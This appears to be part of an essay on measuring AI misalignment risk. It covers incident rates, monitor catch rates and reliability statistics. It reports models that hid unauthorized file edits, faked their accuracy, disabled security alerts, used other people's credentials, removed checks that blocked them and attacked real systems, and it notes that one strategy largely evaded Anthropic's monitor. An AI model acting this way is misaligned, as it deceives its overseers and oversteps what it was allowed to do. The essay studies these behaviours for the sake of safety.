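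The same events can give very different rates, depending on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cybersecurity incidents comprising six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs, and widened the search to some 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. That gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million. The wider search was a good way to look for more incidents, but its denominator is of little use for estimating risk, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts contained enough signs of internet access to need a closer look.

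Some reports count incidents without saying how many tests or tasks produced them. Mother Jones, citing Axios, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got past monitors and guardrails, mostly in internal safety tests. If those incidents came from a few hundred thousand deliberately difficult tests, the rate is high but hardly applies to ordinary use. The rate would be much lower across billions of routine tasks, and it would then apply directly to everyday use.

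### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on nearly every measure, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk so far. The system card explains this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

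In the formula, p fell while the other numbers rose. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, which raises H. It may also solve problems in ways users find harder to follow, which raises m. Users give it longer tasks with less supervision, which raises both m and N. Anthropic found that deceptive behavior was less than half as common as in Claude Opus 4.6. If p halves, but each failure does ten times as much damage and supervisors miss twice the share of failures, the expected harm is ten times higher for the same number of rollouts.

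The rare failures were serious enough to make this plausible. One early version got the answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be suspiciously accurate. Another found a way to edit files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and saw no clear cover-ups by the final model. It also admits it did not know how risky the early versions were when it began using them. In its automated tests, it had trouble reproducing the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened.

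A developer who compared only propensities would therefore have ranked the models in the wrong order of risk. Later models show that propensity and risk can also worsen together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes Mythos 5 as slightly worse than Mythos Preview in behavior tests. It still rates the alignment risk as "low", but notes that the general release of Fable 5, which has the same weights and more safeguards, opens new routes to harm. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. It later acknowledged in an assessment that testing before release gave no warning of misalignment that severe, partly because no test had combined mixed signs of realism with a task that had no permitted solution.

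Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, again judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores so far on the company's automated audit, calculated over thousands of simulated scenarios. By then Anthropic had made the audit more demanding by adding long tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. But a better score still measures p only in the scenarios Anthropic thought to include. It doesn't show whether total risk has fallen, because that also depends on how people use the model.

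### OpenAI's three kinds of evidence

In its 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes three sources of evidence that can inform different parts of the estimate. Fixed tests measure how often a model repeats a known kind of failure, such as bypassing an explicit refusal of access. They allow comparisons between models, but they cover only failures somebody has already thought of, and models may recognize that they are being tested.

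Monitoring training and real use shows which failures occur and how often the situations that lead to them arise. In one case, an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications. But monitors can miss failures, rare ones may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block an action prevent OpenAI from learning what the model would have done next. OpenAI's researchers also use models differently than its customers do.

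OpenAI uses auditor agents to search for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. These AI systems repeatedly change the task and environment to bring out misbehavior. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented replacement records without telling the user. Like other searches for bad behavior, this one doesn't measure how often the behavior occurs. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests and also uses such failures to check whether its safeguards would catch them.

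A search for rare behavior, a fixed test and monitoring of real use can together produce an estimate that none could alone. Suppose an auditor discovers that an agent sometimes borrows a colleague's password when it lacks access. A fixed test then shows that it does so in 2 percent of such situations, and monitoring shows that these situations arise in 1 of every 5,000 real tasks. Multiplying the two rates gives 4 cases per million tasks. This estimate covers only the situation the auditor discovered, and it will be wrong if the agent behaves differently in the test or if the tested situations are easier to resist than the real ones.

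### Can testing alone establish a very low rate?

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that statistical testing can't confirm the extremely low failure rates required of systems such as flight-control software. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

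Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about one half. The same reasoning applies to rollouts. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the test, then after n clean rollouts the probability that the next k will also be clean is

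(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

After a million clean rollouts, the chance that the next million are also clean is about 50 percent, and the chance that a service gets through 2.5 billion messages without a failure is about 1 in 2,500. A developer can be more optimistic only if it has good reasons from outside the test to expect a low rate.

Language models are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because a developer can run many short rollouts at once. A large company can sample three million answers, which is enough to bound the rate at one in a million if all of them are clean. But the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so three million runs that long would take at least 3,400 years of model time. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a clean record for one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

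A risk estimate doesn't have to rest only on tests of how the model behaves. In its risk update, Anthropic estimates separately how likely Mythos Preview is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Separating the two can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 1 rollout in 10 million leads to a harmful act that goes unnoticed. Showing this directly would take 30 million rollouts with no such act. If 300,000 rollouts with no attempts show that attempts are rarer than 1 in 100,000, and monitors catch all of 300 planted attempts, the miss rate is probably below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 10 million.

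The multiplication is valid only if the planted attempts resemble the real ones. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to systems that run several separately written programs as backups for one another. Such systems are very reliable if the programs fail independently, but confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as confirming the system's reliability directly. In Anthropic's tests, its current monitor caught 14 of 15 attacks that a model had devised, but almost none that used the best strategy found by a staff member of METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find such strategies without being told about them, so this part of the case rests on a judgment about the model's abilities.

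Monitoring helps most with harm that builds up gradually and can be reversed. If a model would have to sabotage research 50 times to do serious damage, a monitor that catches only one attempt in ten has a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one, and the developer can then look for the others. The same monitor would have a 90 percent chance of missing a single irreversible act.

Anthropic argues that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once, which would give its monitors several chances to catch it. If a model decides independently at each of many opportunities, the probability of exactly one attack is never much above 37 percent, so the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice than exactly once. But that calculation includes the cases with no attack. When the expected number of attacks is one, an attack that does occur is the only one 58 percent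 of the time. When the expected number is 0.1, it is the only one 95 percent of the time. The argument therefore works for a model that attacks often, but is weakest for very rare behavior, which tests are most likely to miss.

Other evidence doesn't depend on counting failures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Using different kinds of evidence can also reveal problems that one kind misses. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions. The alignment audit failed to detect the problem, but monitoring caught the harmful behavior.

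Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that combining testing with other evidence, such as experience with similar systems and good engineering practice, supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of extremely low failure rates for complex software. For language models, this makes a figure such as one catastrophe in a billion tasks very hard to defend, even with several kinds of evidence. A developer who can't show that p is small enough can still reduce the risk by limiting how many tasks the model performs unsupervised and what it can damage. Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview when it urged organizations using the model to keep it out of settings where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.
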